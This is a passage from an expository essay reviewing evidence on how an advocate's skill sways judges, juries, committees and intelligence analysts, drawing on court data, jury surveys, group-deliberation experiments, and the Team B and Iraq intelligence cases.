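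### Was the assignment really random?

Iyengar's results depend on the assumption that federal districts divided cases at random, which is harder to check than the log in Philadelphia. Districts were supposed to do this, but practice varied. Iyengar therefore tested whether the type of crime or the defendant's age, race and other characteristics predicted the type of lawyer in each district and year, and kept the districts where they didn't. Iyengar also asked the districts about their procedures. After these checks, about 45,000 cases from 45 districts remained.

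A district can pass this test by luck, especially if it has few cases. In *Make-or-Buy?*, Shem-Tov applied a variant of the test to federal data and found that districts rarely passed for long. At one strict threshold, 29 districts passed for two years in a row, six for three years and none for four. Courts are unlikely to switch to random assignment and back so often. Even in districts that passed, the charges differed between the two kinds of lawyer at all but the strictest threshold. Iyengar's eight months may therefore partly reflect differences between the cases.

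Shem-Tov instead compared defendants charged over the same crime. A public defender's office usually can't represent two of them, since one may want to blame the other. In San Francisco, one defendant typically gets a public defender and the rest get private lawyers paid by the court. Shem-Tov found no sign that age, race, criminal record or the seriousness of the charges influenced who got the public defender. Co-defendants also face the same police work and many of the same witnesses, so the merits of their cases are more alike than those of separate cases.

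In San Francisco cases that ended between 2006 and 2016, defendants with public defenders were 3.9 percentage points (6.4%) less likely to be convicted than their co-defendants. They were also 1.8 points (22%) less likely to go to prison, and their prison terms were about 10% shorter. The benefits went mainly to defendants who faced serious charges or had a criminal record, as one would expect if lawyers matter more when the defendant could go to prison.

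A comparison across all San Francisco cases would have suggested that public defenders shortened prison terms by about a third, or by 18% after adjusting for the charges and the defendants. Public defenders there handled most of the minor cases, which made them look better than they were. In Philadelphia, the same comparison made them look worse than they were. Ordinary court statistics can therefore overstate or understate how much lawyers help their clients, and adjusting for the facts in the records may remove only part of the error.

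Comparisons of federal co-defendants can also mislead if they ignore the order of names on the indictment. The first defendant listed usually receives the longest sentence, probably because prosecutors tend to put the most culpable person first, and is also the most likely to get a public defender. When Shem-Tov compared co-defendants without considering the order, those with public defenders received sentences about 12% longer. When Shem-Tov adjusted for it, their sentences were 4.6% shorter, and their conviction rate was about the same.

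Comparing co-defendants has its own weakness, because helping one defendant can hurt the other. If a public defender negotiates a short sentence for a client who agrees to testify against the co-defendant, the co-defendant may get a longer one. The gap between their sentences would then exaggerate how much a public defender reduces punishment overall. This is less of a problem for the Philadelphia rotation, where most cases had only one defendant.

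### Differences between individual lawyers

Public defenders and appointed lawyers differ in pay, colleagues and budgets, so these comparisons show little about how much lawyers in the same job differ from one another. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) measures the differences among appointed lawyers in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. The county assigns private lawyers to poorer defendants from an alphabetical list, moving to the next eligible name each time. The study covers 20,895 minor charges filed between 2013 and 2022 and handled by 180 lawyers.

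The study defined a good lawyer as one who gets more charges dismissed than expected. Simply counting dismissals would mostly measure luck. About 53% of charges were dismissed, so a lawyer's dismissal rate over 100 cases will typically differ from its long-run value by about 5 percentage points through chance alone. If real differences between lawyers are typically only 2.4 points, a lawyer whose rate over 100 cases is 10 points above average is probably only about 2 points better than average.

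Mikdash and colleagues therefore pulled each lawyer's figure towards the average, more so for lawyers with fewer cases. They also left out the current month's cases when estimating a lawyer's quality, so that a lucky dismissal couldn't count both as a sign of quality and as a result of it. With these corrections, a lawyer one standard deviation better than average raised the chance of dismissal by 2.4 percentage points, or about 5%. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised it by 6 points. The effect on jail was smaller, 0.7 to 0.8 points for each standard deviation. Pulling the figures towards the average also narrows their spread, so the real differences between lawyers may be somewhat larger.

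A client couldn't have picked out the better lawyers from their CVs. The better lawyers had slightly less experience on average and were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. Race, experience and law school together explained only 8% of the variation in quality. In San Francisco, too, public defenders' clients did better than court-appointed lawyers' clients, although the typical public defender had about six years of experience and the typical court-appointed lawyer had 22.

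Experience probably isn't harmful. Anderson and Heaton cite a study of randomly assigned public defenders in Nevada, in which each additional year of experience was associated with a 1.7% shorter sentence. The lawyers in Travis County had chosen to accept court appointments, and an experienced graduate of a famous law school who accepts them may be unusual. A judge who uses an advocate's credentials to estimate how much evidence the advocate has missed could therefore be badly wrong.

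How much a lawyer helped also depended on the client's race. Having a lawyer who was one standard deviation better raised the dismissal rate by about 4 percentage points for Black defendants and 2 for White defendants. Lawyers who were unusually good at getting charges dismissed for Black clients were hardly better than average for White clients, although random error in both measures would also make them look less related than they are.

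Mikdash and colleagues found that the extra benefit Black defendants got from the best tenth of lawyers came from dismissals before trial. They found no sign that these lawyers filed more motions for Black clients or took more of their cases to trial. The benefit was concentrated in charges that are hard to prove, such as those that depend on what the defendant intended. For these charges, the best lawyers raised the dismissal rate by 15 points more for Black defendants than for White ones. For charges with clearer evidence, such as driving without a valid licence, the difference could have been due to chance. This fits the argument that skill matters most when the evidence is balanced, though here the lawyers mainly had to persuade prosecutors.

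| Courts | Comparison | Convictions or dismissals | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, murder | Public defender or appointed lawyer | Murder convictions 11 points lower, uncertain | Life sentences 16 points lower |
| San Francisco, co-defendants | Public defender or appointed lawyer | Convictions 3.9 points lower | Prison sentences 1.8 points lower |
| Federal, co-defendants | Public defender or appointed lawyer | No detectable difference in convictions | Prison terms 4.6% shorter |
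| Travis County, minor charges | One standard deviation in lawyers' quality | Dismissals 2.4 points higher | Jail sentences 0.7 to 0.8 points lower |

The largest effects come from Philadelphia, where the stakes were highest and appointed lawyers had very little reason to prepare. In San Francisco, where private lawyers had to meet strict requirements before the court would appoint them, the effects on conviction and prison were much smaller in percentage points. Differences in quality between lawyers can therefore change what happens to a defendant, but the size of the effect depends on how large those differences are. Since few of these cases reached a jury, the figures don't measure how easily jurors or court judges are persuaded.

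### A justice's grades for oral arguments

The US Supreme Court offers a closer look at how people decide between two opposing arguments. The justices mostly decide questions of law, and the evidence is already fixed by the time they hear a case. Each side files written arguments, called briefs, and then its lawyer speaks and answers questions. Harry Blackmun, a justice from 1970 to 1994, graded the lawyers as he listened.

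*The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) compared the grades Justice Blackmun gave lawyers for their oral arguments with the justices' votes. A justice was much more likely to vote for a side if its lawyer had argued better than the opposing lawyer. The grades partly followed conventional signs of a lawyer's credibility and didn't simply reflect Blackmun's political views. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the grades plausibly measure the quality of the argument and that oral arguments affect the final votes. SCOTUSblog's *The Influence of Oral Arguments* describes a companion paper by the same researchers, which used a random sample of 539 cases.

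The main objection is that the analysis didn't control for the briefs. An excellent brief may win the case and may also make it easier for the lawyer to speak well. The merits create the same problem, because a lawyer with the law on their side has better answers to give. Blackmun's grades therefore reflected the quality of the argument as well as the lawyer's skill.

Lawyers with higher grades for oral argument could win more often even if oral argument never changed a vote. Suppose the side with the better legal case wins 70% of the time, and its lawyer gets the higher grade 70% of the time because a better case makes good answers easier to find. The lawyer with the higher grade will then win 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A researcher who saw only grades and votes might wrongly conclude that good speaking wins cases.

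Blackmun may also have given higher grades to arguments he already agreed with, even when his agreement had nothing to do with politics. Once he had started to favour one side, a coherence shift like the one in the mock libel case about an internet message board could have raised his opinion of that side's lawyer. This problem affects the other eight justices' votes less, but those justices read the same briefs and considered the same law. The grades are therefore good evidence that justices tend to side with the lawyer who seems better, but much weaker evidence that a more skilled lawyer could have changed the result.

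### When the court judge and the jury disagree

In a jury trial, the judge and the jury hear the same lawyers. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago asked American judges how they would have decided cases that juries were deciding. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) covers 3,576 criminal trials. The judge and jury agreed in roughly three quarters of them, and when they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient.

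Disagreement between court judges and juries limits their average accuracy. If every case has one correct verdict, one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Disagreement in 25 of every 100 cases therefore means at least 25 errors in their 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy can't exceed 87.5%. It could be much lower, because both may be wrong when they agree. A badly prepared defence can mislead both in the same way, and in experiments both court judges and jurors have missed serious flaws in expert evidence.

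Kalven and Zeisel also asked court judges about the lawyers, and in about three quarters of the trials the judges considered the two sides evenly matched. They found that a mismatch between the lawyers played a part in less than a tenth of the disagreements between juries and court judges. Juries' views of the evidence, and their feelings about the law or the defendant, mattered far more often.

The comparison between juries and court judges detects lawyers' skill only when it affects the two differently, so it doesn't show that skill rarely changes verdicts. If a brilliant defence persuades both the court judge and the jury to acquit, they agree, and the comparison misses the lawyer's influence. The same happens if a poor defence leads both to convict. The explanations for the disagreements also came from the court judges, who were describing why a jury had rejected their own view.

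### Two readings of the same trials

In 2000 and 2001 the National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, collected similar information on more than 300 felony trials in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, DC and the Phoenix area. The jurors described their first votes and deliberations, and the court judges said what verdict they would have reached. Both also rated the lawyers' skill. The court judges again agreed with the juries in about three quarters of the cases.

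Two analyses of these trials seem to contradict each other. One found that when the trial judge would have convicted, juries were much more likely to acquit defendants with private lawyers than those with lawyers provided by the state. The other, Jennifer Bennett Shinall's *Slipping Away from Justice* (*Vanderbilt Law Review*, 2010), found that lawyers' skill affects verdicts less than people commonly believe. According to Anderson and Heaton, Shinall's results also show that the prosecutor's skill mattered more than the defence lawyer's.

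The first analysis compares types of lawyer, and the second compares lawyers' skill. A defendant who can pay for a lawyer may also have a steady job, a cleaner record and respectable friends who can testify. Jurors might acquit such a defendant more readily whoever the lawyer was. Controlling for the court judge's opinion of the case accounts for some of these differences, but not those that affect jurors more than court judges. Nobody assigned private lawyers at random in these trials, and the errors in San Francisco and Philadelphia show how misleading a comparison without random assignment can be.

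Private lawyers may do better work for paying clients without being more skilful. In *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, Agan, Freedman and Owens (2018) found that lawyers assigned by a court generally got worse results than lawyers hired by the client. According to Mikdash and colleagues, Agan et al. concluded that the difference probably had more to do with effort than with less able lawyers accepting assigned cases. That effort may include finding witnesses before the trial. A court judge or juror rating a lawyer's performance can't see the witnesses the lawyer never looked for, so a skill rating will miss part of the benefit of better preparation.

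Studies that rate lawyers' skill can also understate or overstate its effect on verdicts. Two people can watch the same lawyer and give different scores, and this random error weakens any measured link between skill and verdicts. If most lawyers who try felonies are competent and most trials are fairly evenly matched, the data will also contain few of the lopsided contests in which skill would matter most. But jurors who have decided to acquit may give the defence lawyer a better score, so even a small measured link could arise partly because the verdict influenced the ratings.

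The two analyses also describe the size of an effect differently, and a large advantage for a few defendants can be a small effect on verdicts overall. Suppose that, in trials where the judge would convict, juries acquit 12% of defendants with state-provided lawyers and 30% of those with private lawyers. Defendants with private lawyers are then two and a half times as likely to be acquitted. But if only a fifth of defendants have private lawyers, giving them state-provided lawyers instead would change fewer than 4 verdicts in every 100 of these trials, even if the lawyers caused the whole difference.

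Both analyses rely on few cases. The court judge and jury disagreed in about a quarter of the 300 trials, or roughly 75, and private lawyers handled only some of those. A stronger test would combine the two methods, with a court assigning lawyers in rotation and recording the judge's own verdict before the jury returns. Researchers could then measure how much the same lawyers sway the judge and the jury.

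## Experiments and trial data on juries and committees

A jury or committee may respond to a better advocate differently than its members would alone. One member may notice a flaw that the others missed and talk them out of a mistake. Or the advocate may win over most of the members, who then persuade the rest or wear them down. Researchers compare deliberation, in which judges discuss the case before deciding, with independent voting, in which they vote separately.

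### What voting can and can't correct

Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated. All three are right in 0.6³, or 21.6%, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right in 64.8% of cases. The majority of eleven such judges would be right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 would be right 98%. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785. It requires each judge to be right more than half the time.

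A skilled advocate can make the judges' errors correlated. If the advocate always persuades either all three judges or none, they act as one judge and the majority is right only 60% of the time. Partial influence can also lower the majority's accuracy. In the table, each judge is right 80% of the time when the better advocate argues the right side and 40% when that advocate argues the wrong side, which still averages 60%.

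| Number of judges | Majority right, better advocate on the right side | Majority right, better advocate on the wrong side | Overall accuracy | Persuadability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 62% | 0.27 |
| 11 | 99% | 25% | 62% | 0.37 |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 0.49 |

The largest panel almost always decides for the better advocate and is hardly more accurate than chance. But if each judge were right 60% of the time even when the better advocate argued the wrong side, a panel of 101 would be right in 98% of those cases, and the advocate's advantage would almost disappear. Voting therefore corrects the influence of advocates' skill if most judges can resist it, and increases that influence if most can't.

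In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed experiments comparing individuals with groups and found that neither was consistently more biased. They explained this with a mathematical model in which whether a group is more biased than its members depends on its size, how the members lean at first, how strong their bias is and, above all, how the group turns individual opinions into a decision.

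Suppose five jurors decide by majority vote, and hostile news reports raise each juror's chance of voting guilty by 10 percentage points. If the reports raise that chance from 45% to 55%, the group's chance of convicting rises by 19 points. If they raise it from 85% to 95%, the group's chance rises by only 2.5 points, because nearly every group would have convicted anyway.

Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999), in *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries*, showed mock jurors prejudicial publicity and compared the bias of individuals with that of juries. Juries were more biased than individual jurors when the case was close, and less biased when the evidence clearly favoured one side. A lawyer's influence on individual jurors should pass through the group in much the same way, although publicity differs from advocacy. A lawyer's skill probably matters most in close cases, which are also the cases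 where groups may magnify its effect.

### From first votes to verdicts

Real juries usually have to agree, so they talk until nearly everyone has the same view or they give up. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed what 3,497 jurors said about this process in the National Center for State Courts' survey of felony trials.

When a large majority favoured conviction on the first vote, such as 8 of 12 jurors, the jury convicted in 89% of trials. When a large majority favoured acquittal, the jury acquitted in 87%. Of the juries that split almost evenly, 80% still reached a verdict. So if the better lawyer has already won over two thirds of the jurors, the other side avoids defeat in only about one trial in eight or nine, sometimes because the jury reaches no verdict. Munsterman's *Hung Juries* reports from the same survey that juries acquitted in more than 12% of the trials in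 which a large majority had first favoured conviction, but that can't be right if 89% of those juries convicted.

Kalven and Zeisel had found a similar pattern in the 1950s and compared deliberation to developing a photograph, where the picture is already there. But first votes make deliberation look less important than it is, because many juries talk for some time before voting. Strong evidence can also produce both a lopsided first vote and the matching verdict without any pressure from the majority. In the later survey, 20% of jurors said they didn't lean towards either side until deliberation began, and 24% said they changed their minds during it.

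Jurors can also vote with the majority while privately disagreeing. In the survey, jurors reported what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". By Waters and Hans's most cautious measure, 351 jurors, or 10%, would have decided differently from their jury, and 38% of juries had at least one such member. Of these jurors, 269 went along with the majority and 82 held out, so their juries couldn't reach a verdict. Some jurors may have thought the question was about their opinion before deliberation, in which case they went along with the majority because they had been persuaded.

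Dissenters who favoured acquittal held out more often (35%) than those who favoured conviction (12.5%). This may be partly because a juror with a reasonable doubt has a duty not to convict. A lone juror can also block a verdict without persuading anyone. *Are Hung Juries a Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) reports that 42% of hung juries had only one or two holdouts.

These records don't show whether the majority or the dissenters were right, but experiments on questions with known answers can.

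### When a correct minority can win

Suppose Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though many people say they can't tell because they don't know whether Linda is married. If she is, she is looking at unmarried John, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. One person who sees this can prove it to everyone else.

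Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, describe an earlier experiment with logical and mathematical problems. A majority had the right answer in only 3 of 12 groups after five minutes of silent thought, but in all 12 after discussion. Mercier and Claidière tested 1,958 visitors to science fairs in larger groups. Discussion again improved both the individual answers and the majority's answer to such problems. On factual questions, such as how many lifts the Empire State Building has, discussion improved individual answers, but the group's average improved or stayed about the same.

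The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) set out the conditions under which a group member who has the correct answer can prove it to the others. The members must share the same rules of reasoning and have enough information, those who are wrong must be able to recognise a correct solution, and the member who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it. Parts of a trial can meet these conditions. In the falling barrel problem, a juror who counted the barrels could show the others why carelessness caused only 8% of falls. But no juror can prove in this way that a witness was lying, so the number of jurors on each side and their confidence are likely to matter more there.

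Even when a problem has a correct answer, a group's best member often fails to persuade the others. *Group deliberation* cites a review of 50 years of research in which groups typically did about as well as their second-best member.

In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) asked groups of five students to decide by majority vote whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. Some groups could chat by text for up to three minutes first. The table shows the share of correct decisions, with statements sorted by how many people believed the right answer beforehand.

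| Statements | One member, no chat | Group, no chat | One member, after chat | Group, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

On easy statements, chat made individual votes slightly more accurate but group decisions less accurate. If five people are each right 81% of the time and vote independently, their majority should be right 95% of the time. The groups were right only 83% of the time, about as often as one member, because the members had come to agree with one another. On hard statements, voting without discussion magnified a widespread mistake, and chat doubled the groups' accuracy to 44%. Burdea and Woon sorted the statements by difficulty after collecting the answers, but the pattern also held when they removed the easiest and hardest ones.

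Discussion therefore made each group behave much like one better-informed person. Discussion works better than counting votes when a skilled advocate has misled most of the judges, although these groups were still wrong more often than not. When most judges have seen through the advocate, discussion loses some of the protection that independent votes provide. Carro and colleagues found no extra benefit from deliberation when people judged AI debates, while panels that only voted did well.

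A correct minority may also win for poor reasons. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment with the strong and weak studies of rats, students gave their own verdicts and then discussed the case in groups. Groups were more likely to reach the verdict that matched the stronger science when the students on that side talked more about superficial matters, such as the experts' credentials, and less about the research. These students apparently persuaded others more easily with simple points, which an advocate for the weaker science can also supply.

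### Information that never reaches the group

A group can correct a misleading case only if someone mentions what is wrong with it. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) tested whether groups pool what their members know. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom had the most good qualities. When every member read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member read about only some of the best candidate's good qualities, though together the four had the full list. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

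In what psychologists call a hidden profile, a group can identify the best choice only by combining information that its members hold separately. Groups tend to discuss what everyone knows, partly because more people can bring it up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any item they know, an item known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for an item known to only one. Members also arrive with a preference and tend to mention facts that support it. In a review of 65 hidden-profile studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

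Jurors hear the same testimony, so they don't start with a hidden profile in the strict sense, but after a long trial they remember different parts of it. If a skilled lawyer repeats a few points until every juror remembers them, those points will probably dominate the discussion, while a weaker lawyer's best point may be recorded only in one juror's notes.

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned. Persuasive-arguments theory, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, attributes this shift to the number of arguments that members hear for each side, how convincing they are and how many are new to them. Suppose three jurors all know the same argument for B, and each knows two arguments for A that the others don't. After the discussion, all three will know six arguments for A and one for B, and they will be surer of A than they were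 at the start.

People might instead shift because they want to fit in with the group. Burnstein and Vinokur found that learning other people's choices changed opinions when people had a chance to think of reasons for those choices, but had little effect otherwise. In a review of the evidence, Daniel Isenberg (1986) concluded that arguments and comparison with others both contribute to the shift, but that arguments usually have the larger effect. David Myers and Martin Kaplan (1976) found the same kind of shift in mock juries. Discussion made jurors harsher when the evidence of guilt was strong and more lenient when it was weak.

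The theory implies that an argument every juror already remembers won't move the group any further, however well the lawyer put it. A lawyer gains more from discussion by giving different jurors different points to bring up. The side with more arguments then benefits in both the courtroom and the jury room.

Sharing evidence can turn a correct majority into a unanimous mistake. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) gives an example in which five items of evidence favour A, four favour B, and three people each start with three items. Two of them hold more evidence for A, so the majority is right. The third disagrees and shares two items for B that the others hadn't seen. Now everyone holds more evidence for B than for A, and because they all agree, they have no reason to look for more evidence for A.

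Bauer and Haret's model assumes that people share evidence only when they disagree with the majority, and that they accept and count every item they hear. Suppose a very large group faces 60 items for A and 40 for B. If each member starts with fewer than 40 items, the dissenters will reveal all 40 items for B and everyone will switch to B, ending the discussion. If each member starts with somewhat more than 40 items, a few will still favour A after hearing everything for B. They will then be the dissenters and reveal all 60 items for A, and the group will return to A. Bauer and Haret concede that it is probably more realistic to assume that people know only a small part of the evidence.

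In their simulations, the correct side, A, could benefit from having evidence that was harder to find. When evidence for A was moderately harder to find than evidence for B, A's supporters started as a minority, shared what they knew and usually won. When it was much harder to find, A had no supporters and the group agreed on B at once. By analogy, a side with a poor advocate may recover in the jury room if at least a few jurors believe it and know something the others don't.

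### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Committees that agree too easily can ask some members to disagree. In devil's advocacy, part of the group attacks a proposal without offering an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group builds a rival proposal on opposite assumptions, and both sides debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep. Intelligence agencies use red teams for a similar purpose.

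David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) compared two kinds of organised disagreement, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. They asked groups of business students to recommend a strategy for a company. Both kinds of disagreement led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but its recommendations weren't clearly better. Students in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision, which may help explain why committees seldom choose to argue. The experiment measured how good the recommendations looked to raters, not whether the strategies would have worked.

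Dissenters who argue a view they don't hold may be less useful than sincere ones. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared groups that heard a minority view from someone who seemed to believe it with groups that heard it from a devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for what they already believed.

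One explanation is that people can dismiss an assigned critic's arguments as part of the job. A sincere dissenter risks annoying the group, so members have more reason to wonder whether that person has noticed something. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found a similar difference when groups chose what to read before a business decision. Real disagreement among members was more effective than a devil's advocate at making the choice of reading balanced.

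Sincere disagreement can help even if nobody starts out right. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile task about job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members preferred different wrong candidates found the best one more often, mainly because they discussed the information more intensively. Groups with a member who already favoured the best candidate did better still.

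A weak assigned critic could entrench the majority's view, but the evidence for this is indirect. Nemeth's experiments compared sincere critics with assigned ones rather than strong critics with weak ones, and thinking of more reasons for an opinion doesn't always lead to a worse decision. McKenzie and colleagues found that weak replies can backfire, which also suggests entrenchment, but they studied individuals rather than groups. A committee that has rebutted a weak objection may also believe it has tested its proposal.

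Schweiger and colleagues found that assigned criticism can still be better than none. Their critics worked in a subgroup and had time to prepare, unlike a lone member told to object at the end of a meeting. To test for entrenchment directly, researchers could give each committee a strong critic, a weak one or none, pose questions with known answers, and compare the committees' accuracy and confidence.

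### Small groups, then averaging

A committee can keep some benefits of both discussion and independence by splitting into small groups that deliberate separately, then combining their answers. Mercier and Claidière describe an experiment in which 5,180 people estimated quantities, talked in groups of five for about a minute and then revised their answers. Discussion improved both the individual estimates and the average of the whole crowd.

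Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 500 people in text chatrooms, in groups of four (*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, 2026). On a standardised scale, the groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the average of the four members' original answers. The average of 8 groups' answers (32 people) was also more accurate than the average of 32 separate individuals' answers.

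The recorded conversations help explain the improvement. Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. They could average their guesses, or reason that it is about as tall as a building with 100 3.5-metre floors, or 350 metres. Groups that broke a problem into parts like this made smaller errors than groups that mostly swapped numbers, although their members had been no more accurate beforehand. In a second experiment with 240 people, groups told to break problems into parts did better than groups told to combine their initial guesses, so the method itself seems to help.

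People may also learn from discussion whose opinion deserves weight. Goedde-Menke, Diecidue and colleagues (2025), in *Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration*, found that people judged their own competence better after discussing unrelated problems in a group. Giving more weight to those who thought themselves competent then produced more accurate averages. Reputation is a less reliable guide. In the workshops described in *Expert Status and Performance*, experts' average estimates improved substantially after discussion, and the most highly regarded expert often did worse than that average.

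No advocate was trying to mislead the people in these estimation experiments. Averaging reduces errors that differ between groups, but not an error that they all share. Suppose ten small groups estimate the damages in the same lawsuit. Each group's own error is typically $1 million, and a persuasive lawyer adds $500,000 to every estimate. Averaging reduces the first error to about $320,000 but leaves the lawyer's $500,000 unchanged. Separate hearings with different lawyers would let averaging reduce that error too, but the case would have to be presented several times.

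## Intelligence analysis: case histories and tests of method

Unlike juries, intelligence analysts often work without two defined sides, an advocate for each, or a point at which they must decide. A question may have five possible answers, with nobody assigned to argue for them. Analysts also have to find the evidence themselves, from sources who may be lying and foreign governments that hide what they can. The right answer may emerge decades later or never, so analysts can repeat a mistake for years without finding out.

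Agencies have tried to make up for the lack of advocates by setting up rival teams and training analysts to test several explanations at once.

### Team A and Team B

In 1976 the US government had rival teams assess the strength and purpose of Soviet nuclear forces. American agencies regularly produced a joint assessment of these forces, called a National Intelligence Estimate. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, believed the estimates understated the Soviet build-up. It persuaded George Bush, then the director of central intelligence, to let outside experts study the same secret data.

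The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes who was on each side. Team A consisted of the civilian and military analysts already drafting that year's estimate, who held a wide range of views. Team B was made up of three teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the team on objectives, whose members all came from one end of the range of expert opinion.

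The two sides worked separately and then met for three formal debates. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to face opponents the committee called "prestigious and articulate." The debates also had no independent judge, because Team A was writing the estimate that Team B was attacking.

Pipes's Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were building forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. According to Senator Malcolm Wallop, earlier estimates had said that the Soviet Union would not seek that ability, and newer ones said that it might be doing so but couldn't be sure of success. The committee rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had reversed the 1976 estimate. But Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, finds that Team B influenced later estimates, which described Soviet aims in much the same terms.

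The committee concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome on Soviet objectives. Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a team set up to challenge the official view should consist of people who doubted it. Wallop objected that the committee had judged the quality of the arguments while declining to say which side was right. A judge who doesn't know the right answer can still notice that one side sent junior people, but Wallop was correct that this doesn't show which side had the better case.

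### What Soviet records showed

After the Cold War, Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defence official, to check American estimates of how accurate Soviet missiles were. Accuracy mattered because only an accurate missile could destroy American missiles in their underground silos. The table shows the typical miss, the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land.

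| Soviet missiles | American estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First missiles with several independently aimed warheads, as estimated before Team B | 470 m | 650–700 m |
| The same missiles, as estimated after Team B | 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The agencies had already overrated the first missiles, and their estimates became less accurate after Team B challenged them. Podvig considers that change small in itself. The larger error came when American analysts apparently mistook improved versions of the missiles for a more advanced generation expected in the 1980s.

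An invented example shows how much such an error matters. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres. Two warheads aimed at each silo will destroy about 86% of silos if the typical miss is 250 metres, but about 56% if it is 390 metres. In 1981 the agencies reported that a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75% to 80% of the silos. Podvig calculated that the Soviet Union barely reached that ability in 1991.

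The Senate committee had praised the technical debates as the most useful part of the exercise, with real give and take. Yet missile accuracy was a technical question, and the official estimate of it got worse. People can find a debate constructive even when it makes their conclusions less accurate.

Soviet intentions are harder to establish. After the Cold War, senior Soviet officers said they had not sought the ability to strike first and win. Podvig also describes a decision around 1970 to put the new missiles in hardened silos, so that they could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. But retired officers have reasons to describe their plans as defensive, and a country with inaccurate missiles may still want accurate ones.

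Team B still has defenders. The historian Derek Leebaert, quoted in the online encyclopedia article *Team B*, accepts that the team made mistakes but says Russian sources show it was "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". *From the Archives* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025), which reprints parts of the team's report, says that some faults of that period still affect American assessments. The official estimates had also been wrong, but they had been too low. Wallop recalled that they first predicted that the Soviet Union wouldn't try to match the number of American missiles, and then that it wouldn't go far beyond it.

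This case can't show how much the difference in seniority mattered. Team B's members were better known than their opponents, but they also had the support of the board that proposed the contest, and new Soviet missile tests began the following year. To isolate the effect of seniority, an agency would have to hold many such debates and randomly assign either junior or senior analysts to defend the official view in each.

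### Dissent in the 2002 estimate on Iraq

In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the estimate in 2004, and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reviewed it in 2005.

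Much of the nuclear case depended on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else, such as artillery rockets. But the Army's experts on conventional weapons said the tubes were poorly suited to rockets, a judgment the commission later called a serious lapse. A reader who went by credentials would have found specialists on both sides.

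The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes, but also doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department believed, on other grounds, that it was. The secret estimate set out these disagreements, but the public version said only that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. It didn't say that these specialists included the government's main centrifuge experts.

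The case that Iraq had biological weapons depended heavily on an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had spoken to German intelligence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, cite his fabricated account of working on those weapons as an example of a serious failure to evaluate a source. In a trial, the other side could have cross-examined him, but most of the American analysts who relied on his reports never met him.

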